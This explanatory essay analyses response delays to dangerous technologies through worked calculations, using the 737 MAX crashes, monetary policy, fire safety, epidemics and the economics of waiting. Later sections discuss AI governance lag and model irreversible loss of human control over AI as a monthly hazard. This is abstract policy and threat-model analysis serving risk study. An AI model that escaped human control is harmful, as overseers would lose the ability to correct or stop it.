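# Time-to-decision and time-to-action in catastrophic technology risk

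## The stages between recognising a danger and reducing it

After people discover that a technology is dangerous, someone has to persuade those with the power to act that the problem deserves a response. Those people then have to choose a response, put it in place and wait for it to work. Each step takes time, from seconds in a bedroom fire to years in a legislature, and the harm may come first. Economists developed terms for these delays in the 1940s, with recessions in mind. Fire engineers have their own terms, and writers on AI policy have recently begun to discuss the subject.

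Whether there is time to wait before responding to a dangerous technology depends on two durations, measured from the same moment. The *window* is the time until a response can no longer prevent the harm, and the *response time* is the time until a response has reduced the danger. The *margin* is the window minus the response time. If it is negative, the response comes too late. Someone who says that a dangerous system is ten years off has estimated only the window. If the response takes twelve years, waiting is already a mistake. The view that there is time to wait is common, though people assume it more often than they state it. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *The closing window for AI governance* that most AI policy frameworks take for granted that there is time to adapt gradually.

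The response time has four parts:

| Stage | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | someone could first detect the danger | those able to act accept that it may need a response |
| Time-to-decision | they accept this | they make a binding choice about what to do |
| Time-to-action | they make that choice | the measure is in force or in place |
| Effect lag | the measure is in place | the danger actually falls |

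Once a regulator has recognised a danger, the recognition lag no longer counts towards the response time, which is the sum of the other three lags.

### One case through all four stages

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed. Investigators traced the dive to MCAS, an automated flight-control system new to the MAX, which had pushed the nose down, apparently because of faulty sensor data. According to FlightGlobal's chronology, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines on 7 November to make pilots aware of a recovery procedure, and completed a risk analysis of the flaw on 3 December. Recognition therefore took a few weeks at most after the crash, but it took longer under the definition in the table, which counts from the day a thorough review of the design could have caught the flaw.

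The FAA then let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. According to a Boeing statement in Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the risk analysis led the agency to that decision, on the condition that both organisations reinforced the existing pilot procedures. The FAA's administrator later said that the analysis was meant to help determine how quickly to require a fix. The agency had therefore used a quantitative risk analysis in judging that there was time to wait.

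Time-to-action was the longest stage. In a December 2018 document, the FAA expected Boeing to test and install the new software within about seven months, according to ProgramBusiness's *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. A year later, the FAA still had not certified it. The effect lag should be close to zero, since corrected software protects an aircraft starting with its next flight.

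A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA had finished its analysis 97 days earlier. Its planned response would have taken about seven months, so the crash came roughly four months before the response would have been complete. The fix actually took longer, which makes the shortfall at least nine months.

Grounding the fleet was a much faster response to the same danger. The FAA did so three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada, among others, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020). Grounding removed the risk of another crash immediately. The pilot directive was also fast, but it reduced the danger only partly; the FAA's analysts assumed that 1% of crews would fail to carry it out. The response time to a danger therefore depends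 on which response is being timed.

The FAA looks more careless in hindsight than it did on its figures at the time. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the agency's analysts expected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody corrected the flaw, assuming an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Spread evenly, that is one crash every three years, or about 0.2 expected crashes in seven months, though a lifetime average is a poor guide to the rate in the first months. On these figures, a second crash before the fix was unlikely, but the risk was not negligible. A proper calculation would use the probability of being late instead of single dates. The seven-month estimate is harder to excuse, because it was at least five months too short regardless of when the second crash happened.

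### Where the terms come from

The division into stages goes back to Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948). Friedman wanted to know whether governments could steady the economy by reacting to booms and slumps as they came, and he split the delay in reacting into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Economists now usually group these into an *inside lag*, the time a government or central bank takes to recognise the need and decide on a response, and an *outside lag*, the time the economy then takes to respond.

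The table separates two different delays that Friedman's middle lag combines. Friedman observed that a legislature could eliminate the delay in deciding by settling in advance exactly how it would change taxes in a slump. A substantial delay would remain, because officials would still have to inform taxpayers and employers, circulate new forms and give everyone time to adjust their procedures. In the terms used here, time-to-decision would fall to zero, but time-to-action would hardly change.

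Friedman also suspected that a shorter delay at one stage tends to come with a longer delay at another. A central bank can buy or sell securities almost at once, while tax changes take longer and new public spending longer still. The order probably reverses for the lag between action and effect, since spending puts people to work straight away and monetary measures take longest to have an effect. Friedman called this reasoning conjectural and said that trustworthy measurements did not exist. But his warning that a measure quick to adopt can be slow to work applies in other fields too. The economists Cagan and Schwartz likewise note that a long outside lag (after action) can cancel the flexibility that a short inside lag (before action) provides, so an institution cannot reliably judge the total delay from the stage it controls best.

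### Whose clock?

Cagan and Schwartz measure the "inside lag" from the moment the central bank supplies reserves to the banks until the money stock changes, so theirs begins after the decision, where most economists' inside lag ends. Small differences in what is measured can change an estimate a great deal. Hamburger (1971), in *The Lag in the Effect of Monetary Policy*, surveyed estimates of how long monetary policy takes to work and found that they depended heavily on which variable researchers used to represent the policy, even for the same economy. When they used the money supply, the full effect on national income arrived within four or five quarters. When they used nonborrowed reserves (the reserves that banks hold without having borrowed them from the central bank), less than 40% of the effect had arrived by then, and the full effect took two and a half years.

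Fire engineering shows why the window and the response time need to be placed on a single timeline. Engineers compare "available safe escape time", the window, with "required safe escape time", the response time. In *Improving Smoke Alarm Performance*, Cleary (2014) applied this comparison to test fires in upholstered chairs. The fires that began by smouldering stayed in a slow early phase for at least 4,840 seconds, or about eighty minutes. After that, the fitted growth curves reach about one megawatt in two to five minutes. The window is therefore more than eighty minutes from ignition, but a sleeper whose alarm sounds at minute seventy-nine may have only a few minutes left to escape. Cleary's calculation accounts for this by timing the fire from ignition and starting the occupants' escape at the alarm, on the same timeline.

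*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) lists US measures touching on AI that took 435, 445 and 664 days to go from proposal to enactment. Those figures leave out the time before a bill was drafted and the time after it was signed. The delay after signing can be long. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, by the Centre for Future Generations' count, and legislators adopted it in 2024. Some of its obligations for high-risk systems apply only from August 2028, according to the timetable in Liu (2026), *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*. For those rules, the time-to-action is about as long as the legislative process, or longer.

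Liu, who writes about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, measures institutional delay from a verified signal until either an enforceable obligation changes or a formal regulatory review opens. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The opening of a review is an early endpoint by the definitions above, because a review usually comes before any binding choice. A government that had just opened one could still have most of its time-to-decision ahead of it. Liu also points out that institutions may respond quickly to the deployments they can see while reporting covers only a small share of deployments, so the average delay can be short even when nobody has started measuring the delay for many dangers.

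None of these numbers is wrong. They just cannot stand in the same column until someone has matched their start and end points.

### The latest safe starting date

With both clocks starting now, write W for the window, R for the response time still ahead and w for the length of the proposed wait. The response finishes at w + R, and the harm becomes unpreventable at W. Waiting is safe only if

w + R < W.

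Moving R to the other side gives w < W − R, so the wait has to be shorter than the margin. The latest safe starting date is the date the window closes minus the response time. In the ISO technical report that iTeh Standards lists as *Fire-safety engineering*, designers compare the two escape times and then apply a margin of safety, which makes the latest starting date earlier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger can no longer be prevented after 36 months. A government needs 10 months to decide on a rule and 12 to bring it into force, and the rule takes another 6 to reduce the danger. The full response takes 28 months, so the government must start by month 8. If it waits a year for better evidence, the response finishes in month 40, four months too late, even though the government started two years before the deadline.

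By the same subtraction, a seven-month software fix for the MAX had to begin by 10 August 2018 to prevent the second crash, on 10 March 2019. That was before the first crash, so once the FAA had recognised the danger, the fix would have come too late however promptly Boeing began. Only a faster measure could have worked. A grounding that took three days had to begin by 7 March, but the FAA could not have worked out that date from its analysis, which gave an estimate of the number of accidents over decades.

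The system-dynamics researcher John Sterman has used a kettle to show when waiting for a sign does work. People can safely leave a kettle on the flame until it whistles, because it whistles almost as soon as it boils and they can remove it within seconds, whereas it needs minutes to boil dry. Sterman was arguing against the wait-and-see view of climate change, where delays separate policy from emissions, emissions from concentrations, concentrations from warming, and warming from its damage. Carbon dioxide also accumulates like water in a bath. If the tap runs faster than the drain, the level keeps rising even when the flow from the tap is steady, a point that most of the graduate students in an experiment by Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney missed. The effect lag in such a system is long, and the danger may keep growing for part of it.

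Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX took little time, but the signal that prompted it was the second crash. A short response time makes it safe to wait for a signal only if the signal comes before the harm by more than the time the response takes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a "control lag", in which the interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess each change and respond adequately. This resembles the basic condition but is weaker, because the interval between changes is not a window. Many changes may pass before one does harm that nobody can prevent. The paper acknowledges that a control lag does not show that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready.

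### Lags that people choose

So far we have treated R as a fixed number, but in practice it is partly a *policy variable*. People influence it through decisions about staffing, legal authority, procedure and preparation, often without thinking of them as choices about time.

American responses to recessions show how much procedure affects the speed of action. The Federal Reserve's policy committee meets eight times a year, its members can confer by telephone between meetings, and its trades can begin as soon as it decides, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Tax changes have to go through Congress. In 1960, an adviser proposed a tax cut to John F. Kennedy as a remedy for that year's recession. Kennedy recommended it to Congress in 1962, and Congress passed it in 1964, three years after the recession had ended. Some of that delay came from disagreement over taxes, which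 a faster procedure would not have removed. Friedman argued, in a passage reprinted by the American economic research institute AIER, that inertia and politics also delay the reversal of discretionary policies, even after they have turned out to be wrong.

In 1948 Friedman proposed making some of the responses automatic. If tax receipts fall and unemployment payments rise without a new decision in a slump, nobody needs to recognise the slump first, so the first lag disappears, and sensible administration can make the second negligible. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, describes programmes that go further by using a trigger, a rule fixed beforehand that starts or expands economic relief at the beginning of a downturn and winds it down later. In the invented example above, a rule agreed in advance might cut the time to decide from 10 months to 2. The latest safe start would then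 move from month 8 to month 16, so waiting a year, which was too long before, would be safe.

Preparation also helps individuals, though its effect is easy to overstate. In Cleary's model, people who expect an alarm take a median of 16 seconds to start moving, compared with 35 for ordinary occupants, but the 35 seconds include waking two other people. The medians for just waking and getting up are about 6 and 8 seconds respectively.

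Because R can change, the effect of waiting on the margin depends on what people do in the meantime. An idle month uses up a month of margin. If officials spend that month drafting the rule and hiring inspectors, they may shorten the later response by nearly a month and so lose almost no margin. Waiting can also lengthen the response. Liu cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to shape before its consequences are clear and harder to control once it is embedded. If firms and customers come to depend on a product while a regulator watches, the eventual response takes longer, and each month of waiting uses up more than a month of margin.

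Institutions cannot shorten every part of a delay. Friedman thought that legal or administrative reform could do little, if anything, about the lag between a fiscal or monetary action and its effects, and legislation cannot make carbon dioxide leave the air faster. An analyst who reports that a response "takes five years" should therefore say how much of that time comes from the physical or economic system and how much from the present rules. The analyst should also estimate how long the response could take if the institution prepared.

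## How response time enters the risk calculation

The condition w + R < W requires a single number for the response time and another for the window. Security planners use a similar rule to prepare for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. *Getting Started With Quantum Security & PQC* gives it as X + Y > Q, where X is how many years an organisation's data must stay secret, Y is how many years it needs to replace its encryption, and Q is the expected number of years until such a computer exists. When the inequality holds, the organisation is already late. Y is the response time, and the window is Q − X, because a thief can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once the computer exists. With invented figures, if data must stay secret for 7 years and the computer is 12 years away, the window is 5 years, and an organisation that needs 6 years to replace its encryption is too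 slow.

Nobody knows Q, and Y is usually a guess as well. An organisation whose best guesses leave a year to spare still needs to estimate its *chance of being late*, which is the probability that w + R exceeds W.

### The chance of being late

Suppose that a response takes 2, 4 or 8 years and that the window is 3, 6 or 12 years, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in each case, and that the two times are independent. The middle values, 4 and 6, suggest two years of slack, and the averages, 4.5 and 6.75, suggest 2.25 years.

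To find the chance of being late, take each possible response time, multiply its probability by the probability that the window closes before the response finishes, and add up the results:

| Response time | Start now | Start after 1.5 years | Start after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (probability 1/4) | beats every window: 0 | too late for a 3-year window: 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | too late for a 3-year window: 1/16 |
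| 4 years (probability 1/2) | too late for a 3-year window: 1/2 × 1/4 = 2/16 | too late for a 3-year window: 2/16 | too late for a 3- or 6-year window: 1/2 × 3/4 = 6/16 |
| 8 years (probability 1/4) | too late for a 3- or 6-year window: 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 | too late for a 3- or 6-year window: 3/16 | too late for a 3- or 6-year window: 3/16 |
| **Chance of being late** | **5/16 = 31.25%** | **6/16 = 37.5%** | **10/16 = 62.5%** |

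So even an immediate start fails almost a third of the time. After a 1.5-year wait, the middle values still leave half a year of slack, but the chance of being late is 37.5%.

With an immediate start, all of the risk comes from the tails, because every late combination includes either the slowest response or the shortest window. If the response instead took 3, 4 or 5 years and the window were 5, 6 or 7, the middle values would be the same but the chance of being late would be zero. Once a wait has used up the two-year slack between the middle values, the 4-year response also misses the 6-year window, which accounts for the whole rise from 37.5% to 62.5%.

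Nuclear engineers make the same calculation for control-room crews. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a method. The analyst estimates probability distributions for the time a crew requires and the time available, then computes the probability that the time required is longer. Both times are measured from when the operators acknowledge the alarm, so any delay before that point reduces the time available.

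The NRC method combines this probability, Pt, with the probability Pc that the crew makes a mistake even with enough time. The total chance of failure is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). If a timely response in the example above still failed 10% of the time, the total chance of failure with an immediate start would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.6875, or about 38%. Analysts estimate Pt by assuming that people work at a normal pace, and they count errors caused by time pressure under Pc. Similarly, a legislature that rushes a bill may reduce its chance of being late but increase its chance of passing a rule that doesn't work.

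Most crews finish in about the same time, but a few take far longer. Researchers fitted four distributions to recorded completion times, and the lognormal, which has a long tail on the slow side, fit best. NRC staff had too little information to recommend a distribution for the time available. They suggest starting with a lognormal and repeating the calculation with three alternatives, because the overlap between two low-probability tails can change the result a great deal. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that single estimates of the time required can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and conditions. They could draw on a large set of simulated accidents. An analyst who wants equivalent estimates for new technology laws has far fewer cases, and the slow tail is the hardest part to estimate from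 a small sample.

### When the two times are correlated

A fast-moving danger may frighten people into responding faster. The FAA planned on seven months for a software fix after the first 737 MAX crash, but grounded the fleet within three days of the second. If people always responded faster to faster dangers, the 2-year response would go with the 3-year window, the 4-year response with the 6-year window, and the 8-year response with the 12-year window. A response that started immediately would then always finish in time, with margins of one, two and four years.

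With the same pairing, a three-year delay exceeds both the one-year and the two-year margins, so the response is late 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% if the times are independent.

Without knowing how the two times are related, an analyst can only set limits on the probability of being late. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) states the general form of these limits, which Makarov first proved in 1982. The same problem arises in medicine, because doctors can learn how patients fare with and without a drug but can't observe both outcomes in the same patient. By year 6, the window has closed with probability 75%, but after a three-year wait the response has finished with probability only 25%. The probability of being late is therefore at least the difference, 50%, however the two times are related.

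| Wait | Independent times | Fast danger, fast response | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25% | 0% | 0% to 50% |
| 1.5 years | 37.5% | 25% | 25% to 50% |
| 3 years | 62.5% | 75% | 50% to 75% |

The hope that alarm will speed up a response justifies assuming a short delay at most. A fast-moving danger may slow the response by overwhelming the people who have to respond. It may also go unnoticed, however fast it moves, and so prompt no hurry at all.

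### Dangers that can strike at any time

Some dangers have no fixed deadline for action. A faulty aircraft, for example, can crash on any flight. For these dangers, it is easier to use a *hazard rate*, the chance per month that the harm happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats an irreversible loss of human control over AI this way. At a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, the total over twelve months is 0.12, so the chance of losing control that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or roughly 11%.

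If the hazard is a constant h until the response takes effect, the chance that the harm comes first is

1 − e^(−hR).

The FAA's analysis of the MAX implied about 0.2 expected crashes in the seven months it allowed for the fix, or an 18% chance of at least one crash. Over the twelve months or more that the fix needed, the chance rises to at least 29%. Both figures assume a constant crash rate, but they are more useful for the decision than "one crash every three years". They differ only in the estimated response time, yet an agency that accepted the first risk might have rejected the second.

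*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also distinguishes the hazard that builds up every month a model of a given capability exists from the hazard that builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. A slow response always adds to the monthly hazard, but it adds to the hazard from new capability only if developers keep improving their models in the meantime.

### The expected cost of delayed action

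The chance of being late treats every late response as equally bad and every timely one as equally good. Often the harm simply gets worse the longer people wait. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, and Adam Seiver, a critical-care physician, dealt with both kinds of case in *Time-Critical Action* (1997), which concerns the transport of injured patients. Their *expected cost of delayed action* (ECDA) is the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later:

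ECDA = max over A [ Σⱼ p(Hⱼ) · u(A, Hⱼ, t₀) ] − max over A [ Σⱼ p(Hⱼ) · u(A, Hⱼ, t) ]

Here A is an action, the Hⱼ are the possible states of the world (such as different injuries), p(Hⱼ) is the probability of each given the evidence, and u is how good the outcome is if someone takes action A at a given time. The present is t₀, and t is the later time.

One of their cases is an unconscious motorcyclist. The most likely diagnosis is a severe, permanent brain injury, for which speed makes little difference. But there is a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, and then the patient would benefit from immediate transport. As an invented example, suppose the other 90% of the probability goes to the brain injury, which gives a 20% chance of survival whenever the ambulance arrives. Suppose also that a patient with the bleed has an 80% chance with immediate transport and 40% after an hour. The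 overall chance of survival is then 26% with immediate transport and 22% after an hour. The delay lowers it by four percentage points, entirely because of the less likely diagnosis. Ranking dangers by likelihood can therefore be a poor guide to which of them needs attention first.

NASA used the idea in Vista, a system that helped flight engineers in Houston monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes how an engineer facing an engine fault might have to choose between continuing a burn, which could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping it, which could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. Early versions of Vista could rank possible faults by the expected loss from delay in reviewing them.

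Horvitz and Seiver distinguish several ways that the loss from delay can grow. It may rise steadily, or stay near zero until a deadline and then jump, or the deadline itself may be uncertain. The nine-combination example above has an uncertain deadline. If being late means a loss of 100, the first 18 months of waiting add 6.25 to the expected loss and the next 18 months add 25, ignoring anything learned in the meantime. A government that lost little by waiting 18 months would be wrong to infer that waiting another 18 months would carry the same risk.

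If the harm from delay doesn't grow at a constant rate, the harm from one more month depends on how long the danger has already been developing, which the people responding may not know. Horvitz and Seiver deal with this by averaging over the possible starting times.

The formula also assumes that people will choose the best available action after the delay. If they choose a worse one, the loss from delay is larger than the formula gives. Under Horvitz and Seiver's equations, the result is therefore a lower bound on that loss, though they call it an upper bound.

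### A moving threshold for action

How probable does a danger have to be before acting is worthwhile? In an earlier paper, *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (1991), Horvitz and Rutledge show that the answer changes as time passes. Let c be the cost of acting when the danger turns out not to be real, and b the net benefit of acting when it is. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of the danger exceeds

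p* = c / (c + b).

If delay makes the action less useful, b falls and p* rises, so people who wait for stronger evidence may need more of it to justify acting. Suppose, in the nine-combination example, that a response costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if the danger is real and the response arrives in time. A response started immediately has a 68.75% chance of arriving in time, so the expected saving is 6.875 if the danger is real, and p* is 1 divided by 6.875, or 14.5%. After 18 months p* is 16%, and after three years it is nearly 27%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real should therefore act today or in 18 months, but not in three years, even though their estimate hasn't changed.

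The threshold probability for acting can also fall if delay makes inaction worse faster than it makes action less effective, because b then grows. An example would be a slow leak that is about to reach a town's water supply.

Horvitz and Rutledge tested these ideas with Protos, a program that calculated when to stop analysing a patient's symptoms and recommend a treatment. For a patient with possible heart failure, it stopped after 115 seconds. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made delay more harmful, it stopped after 30 seconds. In some cases, though, the program took longer when delay was more harmful, because the threshold moved along with the range of probabilities it was still trying to narrow.

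### Harm that doubles

Epidemics and self-spreading software can grow exponentially, at least at first. If the number of cases doubles every D days, then starting from N₀ there are N₀ × 2^(t/D) cases after t days. A delay of d days replaces t with t + d. Dividing the later total by the earlier one cancels both N₀ and t, which leaves the multiplier

2^(d/D).

A 7-day delay at a 3-day doubling time multiplies total cases by 2^(7/3), or about five. The factor is the same early or late in the outbreak, so a later delay adds more cases. The week turns 100 cases into about 500, or 10,000 into about 50,000. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same growth in generations of infection. If each case infects 2.5 others, a delay of two generations makes the outbreak about six times as large.

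The stages of a response add up in time, but their effects on the harm multiply. If cases double every 3 days, they grow about fivefold in a week, so taking a week to decide and another week to act leads to about 25 times as many cases. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated roughly this doubling time for Europe early in the pandemic. The lag before a measure showed any effect also mattered there, because confirmed cases could grow eightfold in those nine or more days.

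Exponential growth can be slow. With a doubling time of 30 days, the same 7-day delay adds only about 18%. But the growth looks harmless for most of its course. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to epidemic growth, describes an Olympic swimming pool that starts with one drop of water, and the amount doubles every ten seconds. The pool overflows after six minutes, but at five minutes it is only about 1.5% full. If turning off the tap takes a minute, somebody has to start when the pool looks almost empty. If harm doubles every D, a response that takes R must begin before the harm reaches 2^(−R/D) of the level to be avoided.

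The multiplier describes growth that nothing has yet slowed. Over a whole epidemic, acting earlier isn't always better. *Optimal intervention strategies for minimizing total incidence during an epidemic* (2022) models a lockdown that lasts exactly 20 days and finds that starting too early is about as bad as starting too late. Even adding seven days at the start, with the same end date, led to more total infections because a second wave followed. By contrast, *Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes* (2020) finds that delay raises the average costs of both the infections and the measures against them. It compares a society that holds infections steady from the start with one that lets them rise and then forces them back down to the original level.

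The models differ in what happens after the response. Early action helps in the 2020 model because society keeps infections under control afterwards. In the 2022 model, the restrictions end on a fixed date, when enough people can still catch the disease to start another wave. For a technological danger, too, the growth multiplier is a good guide to the harm caused by delay only if the response stays in place for as long as the danger can return.

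### Capability times and response times in AI

The failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes its "control lag" as an inequality:

τ_capability < τ_response

The left side of the inequality is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems, and the right side is the time an adequate response takes. The paper uses the same inequality for AI-assisted research, which could shorten that interval.

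The paper cautions that such a lag does not show that safeguards fail, and that the inequality does not prove that AI capabilities are outgrowing society's ability to control them. Proving that would require a common scale for capability and control, since a small, frequent change may matter much less than a large, rare one, and the paper offers no such scale.

Comparable figures for the speed of AI development and the speed of government response are hard to find. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* compares US provisions that took 445 and 664 days to enact with the gap of under 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. At that pace, OpenAI could release four to six models while Congress passed one provision. But the 445-day provision concerned AI training for government purchasing staff, and the 664-day provision concerned a research fellowship in hydrology.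 Neither was a response to a dangerous capability, so they are weak evidence of how fast Congress would act if it were alarmed. A new version number is also weak evidence of a consequential change.

Frequent changes can also make a response ineffective even when it is on time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers can now make models more capable by using more computation when the models run, which such a threshold may not capture. In the NRC's terms, this failure belongs under Pc, not Pt.

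In a simple model, the risk of catastrophe falls steadily as response time shortens, with no sudden drop when response time becomes shorter than the interval between changes. Suppose that a consequential change arrives every 3 months, each change opens a gap in the safeguards, and closing a gap takes 12 months. If institutions can work on several gaps at once, about four are open at any time. With an invented hazard of 0.001 a month from each open gap, the chance of catastrophe is about 4.7% a year. Cutting the response time to 6 months halves the number of open gaps and lowers the chance to about 2.4%. Cutting it to 2 months, which is less than the interval between changes, still leaves a chance of about 0.8%. The risk depends on the ratio of response time to that interval and on how dangerous each gap is. If existing safeguards cover every change, no gaps open and the risk is zero whatever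 the ratio.

The result is different if a single team has to handle the changes one at a time. If a change arrives every 3 months and each takes 12 months to handle, the team's backlog grows by three changes every year for as long as that pace continues. The inequality then marks a real threshold. Adding a second team would slow the backlog's growth but not stop it, because keeping up would take four teams.

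## When it pays to wait for more information

The calculations so far include the losses from delay but leave out what people may learn in the meantime. In the nine-combination example, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real should pay for a response today if the only alternative is never to respond. But they could also wait, find out whether the danger is real, and pay only if it is. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about motorways, factories and wild land, and their standard result favours waiting.

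### The option to decide later

Suppose a government is considering digging a canal through Everglades National Park. The usual test is whether the canal's benefits exceed the cost of construction plus the value of the recreation lost. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, argue that this test is wrong, because the government can still dig next year if it waits but can never restore the park once it digs. Digging now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and the value of that chance is the *option value of waiting*.

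McDonald and Siegel calculate this value for a project with a fixed cost F and a benefit V that drifts up and down at random, as a share price does. The best policy is to invest once V reaches

V* = F × ε / (ε − 1),

where ε is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ. Here ρ is the discount rate, α is the expected growth of the benefit, and σ² is the variance of that growth. With a discount rate of 2%, no expected growth and a variance of 0.02 (swings of about 14% a year), ε is 2, so the investor should wait until the benefit is twice the cost. A project that would only break even today is still worth 25 cents per dollar of its cost, purely as an option.

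The argument for waiting weakens quickly if the opportunity can disappear. McDonald and Siegel also consider a benefit that can suddenly drop to zero, for instance because a rival launches a better product. A yearly chance of such a drop has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Adding a 10% yearly chance to the 2% rate above raises ε to 4, so the investor should act once the benefit is 1.33 times the cost. A precaution against a danger has the same structure, where F is its cost, V is the harm it would prevent, and the drop to zero is the moment when it becomes too late to act.

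*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the principle without mathematics: an investor should invest only when deferring costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

### Two things that nobody can undo

Two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, made the same case for preserving natural land. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* used the example of a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for the argument: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Without an opportunity to learn, waiting only delays a choice that will be just as uncertain later. *The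 Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

In the Paris example, waiting protects the forest, but when a dangerous technology is already in use, waiting to take precautions leaves the danger in place. The same argument can therefore support either waiting or acting, depending on which is harder to reverse: the money spent on an unnecessary precaution or the harm caused by delay. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes this conflict for pollution, where irreversible policy costs favour a later or weaker policy and irreversible damage favours a sooner or stronger one.

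According to Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, the economic effect is often the larger of the two, because policies involve both sunk costs and political inflexibility. Sims re-examined that finding for an environment with a tipping point that people can still avoid. Catastrophic technology risks often have such a point, so the general finding is weak evidence about them. Precautions also differ widely in how much of their cost is sunk. The FAA could stop the losses from grounding the 737 MAX by ordering an end to the grounding, but an organisation that replaces all its encryption can't recover the expense if quantum computers never arrive.

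### Act now or wait: a worked example

Return to the nine combinations of response time and window, in which the chance of being late is 31.25% for an immediate start, 37.5% after 1.5 years and 62.5% after 3 years. Suppose the danger is real with probability 0.2, the precaution costs 10, and waiting reveals the truth. Someone who acts now pays the 10 whether or not the danger is real. Someone who waits pays only if it is, but is then more likely to be late. If the harm is 100, the expected losses are

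- acting now: 10 + 0.2 × 0.3125 × 100 = 16.25
- acting after 1.5 years, if the danger is real: 0.2 × (10 + 0.375 × 100) = 9.5
- acting after 3 years, if the danger is real: 0.2 × (10 + 0.625 × 100) = 14.5

The same calculation for a harm of 1,000 gives a different answer:

| Harm | Act now | Wait 1.5 years | Wait 3 years | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.25 | **9.5** | 14.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | **72.5** | 77 | 127 | 200 |

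Even a three-year wait is better than acting now if the harm is the smaller one. For the larger harm, acting now is best, even though the precaution still has an 80% chance of being wasted.

To get a general rule, write p for the probability that the danger is real, C for the cost of the precaution, H for the harm, and L(w) for the chance of being late after a wait of w. Waiting is better than acting now if

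(1 − p) × C > p × H × [L(w) − L(0)].

The left side is the money that waiting saves when the danger turns out not to be real, and the right side is the extra harm from being late more often. In the example, waiting 18 months saves 8 and adds 0.0125 × H, where H is the harm, so acting now is better once H exceeds 640, or 64 times the cost of the precaution.

The rule depends on how much waiting *increases* the chance of being late. If a response would probably come too late even if it started now, there is little reason to hurry, however frightening the danger. If responses were always fast when dangers were fast, starting immediately would never be too late, but waiting 18 months would raise the chance of being late from zero to 25%. The harm above which acting now is better would then fall from 640 to 160. Waiting can therefore be harder to justify when an immediate response is more likely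 to arrive in time.

How soon the information arrives also matters. In this example, every response that would have been on time has at least a year to spare, so waiting eleven months doesn't make a late response more likely. If the truth were known by then, waiting would be the better choice even with a harm of 1,000, with an expected loss of 64.5.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information might not arrive. Suppose that an 18-month wait either reveals the truth or reveals nothing, and that people respond anyway if they learn nothing. With a harm of 100, waiting is better than acting now if the probability of learning the truth is above 16%. For a three-year wait, that probability has to be above 78%. After three years, however, responding without new information is worse than not responding. If people who have learned nothing don't respond, the threshold falls to 68%.

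The rule also assumes that the precaution would cost the same later as now, that its whole cost is lost if it proves unnecessary, and that a late response costs as much as a timely one but prevents nothing. It assumes that people respond as soon as they learn the truth, and that they learn it from something other than the harm itself, which is far from guaranteed. Because the rule compares averages, it gives no extra weight to a loss from which a society could not recover.

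### When the response takes years

Firms face a form of response time when they invest, because a new factory earns nothing until it is built. Economists had generally found that uncertainty about demand makes firms wait to invest. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) showed that a construction lag can reverse this effect, so that uncertainty makes firms invest sooner.

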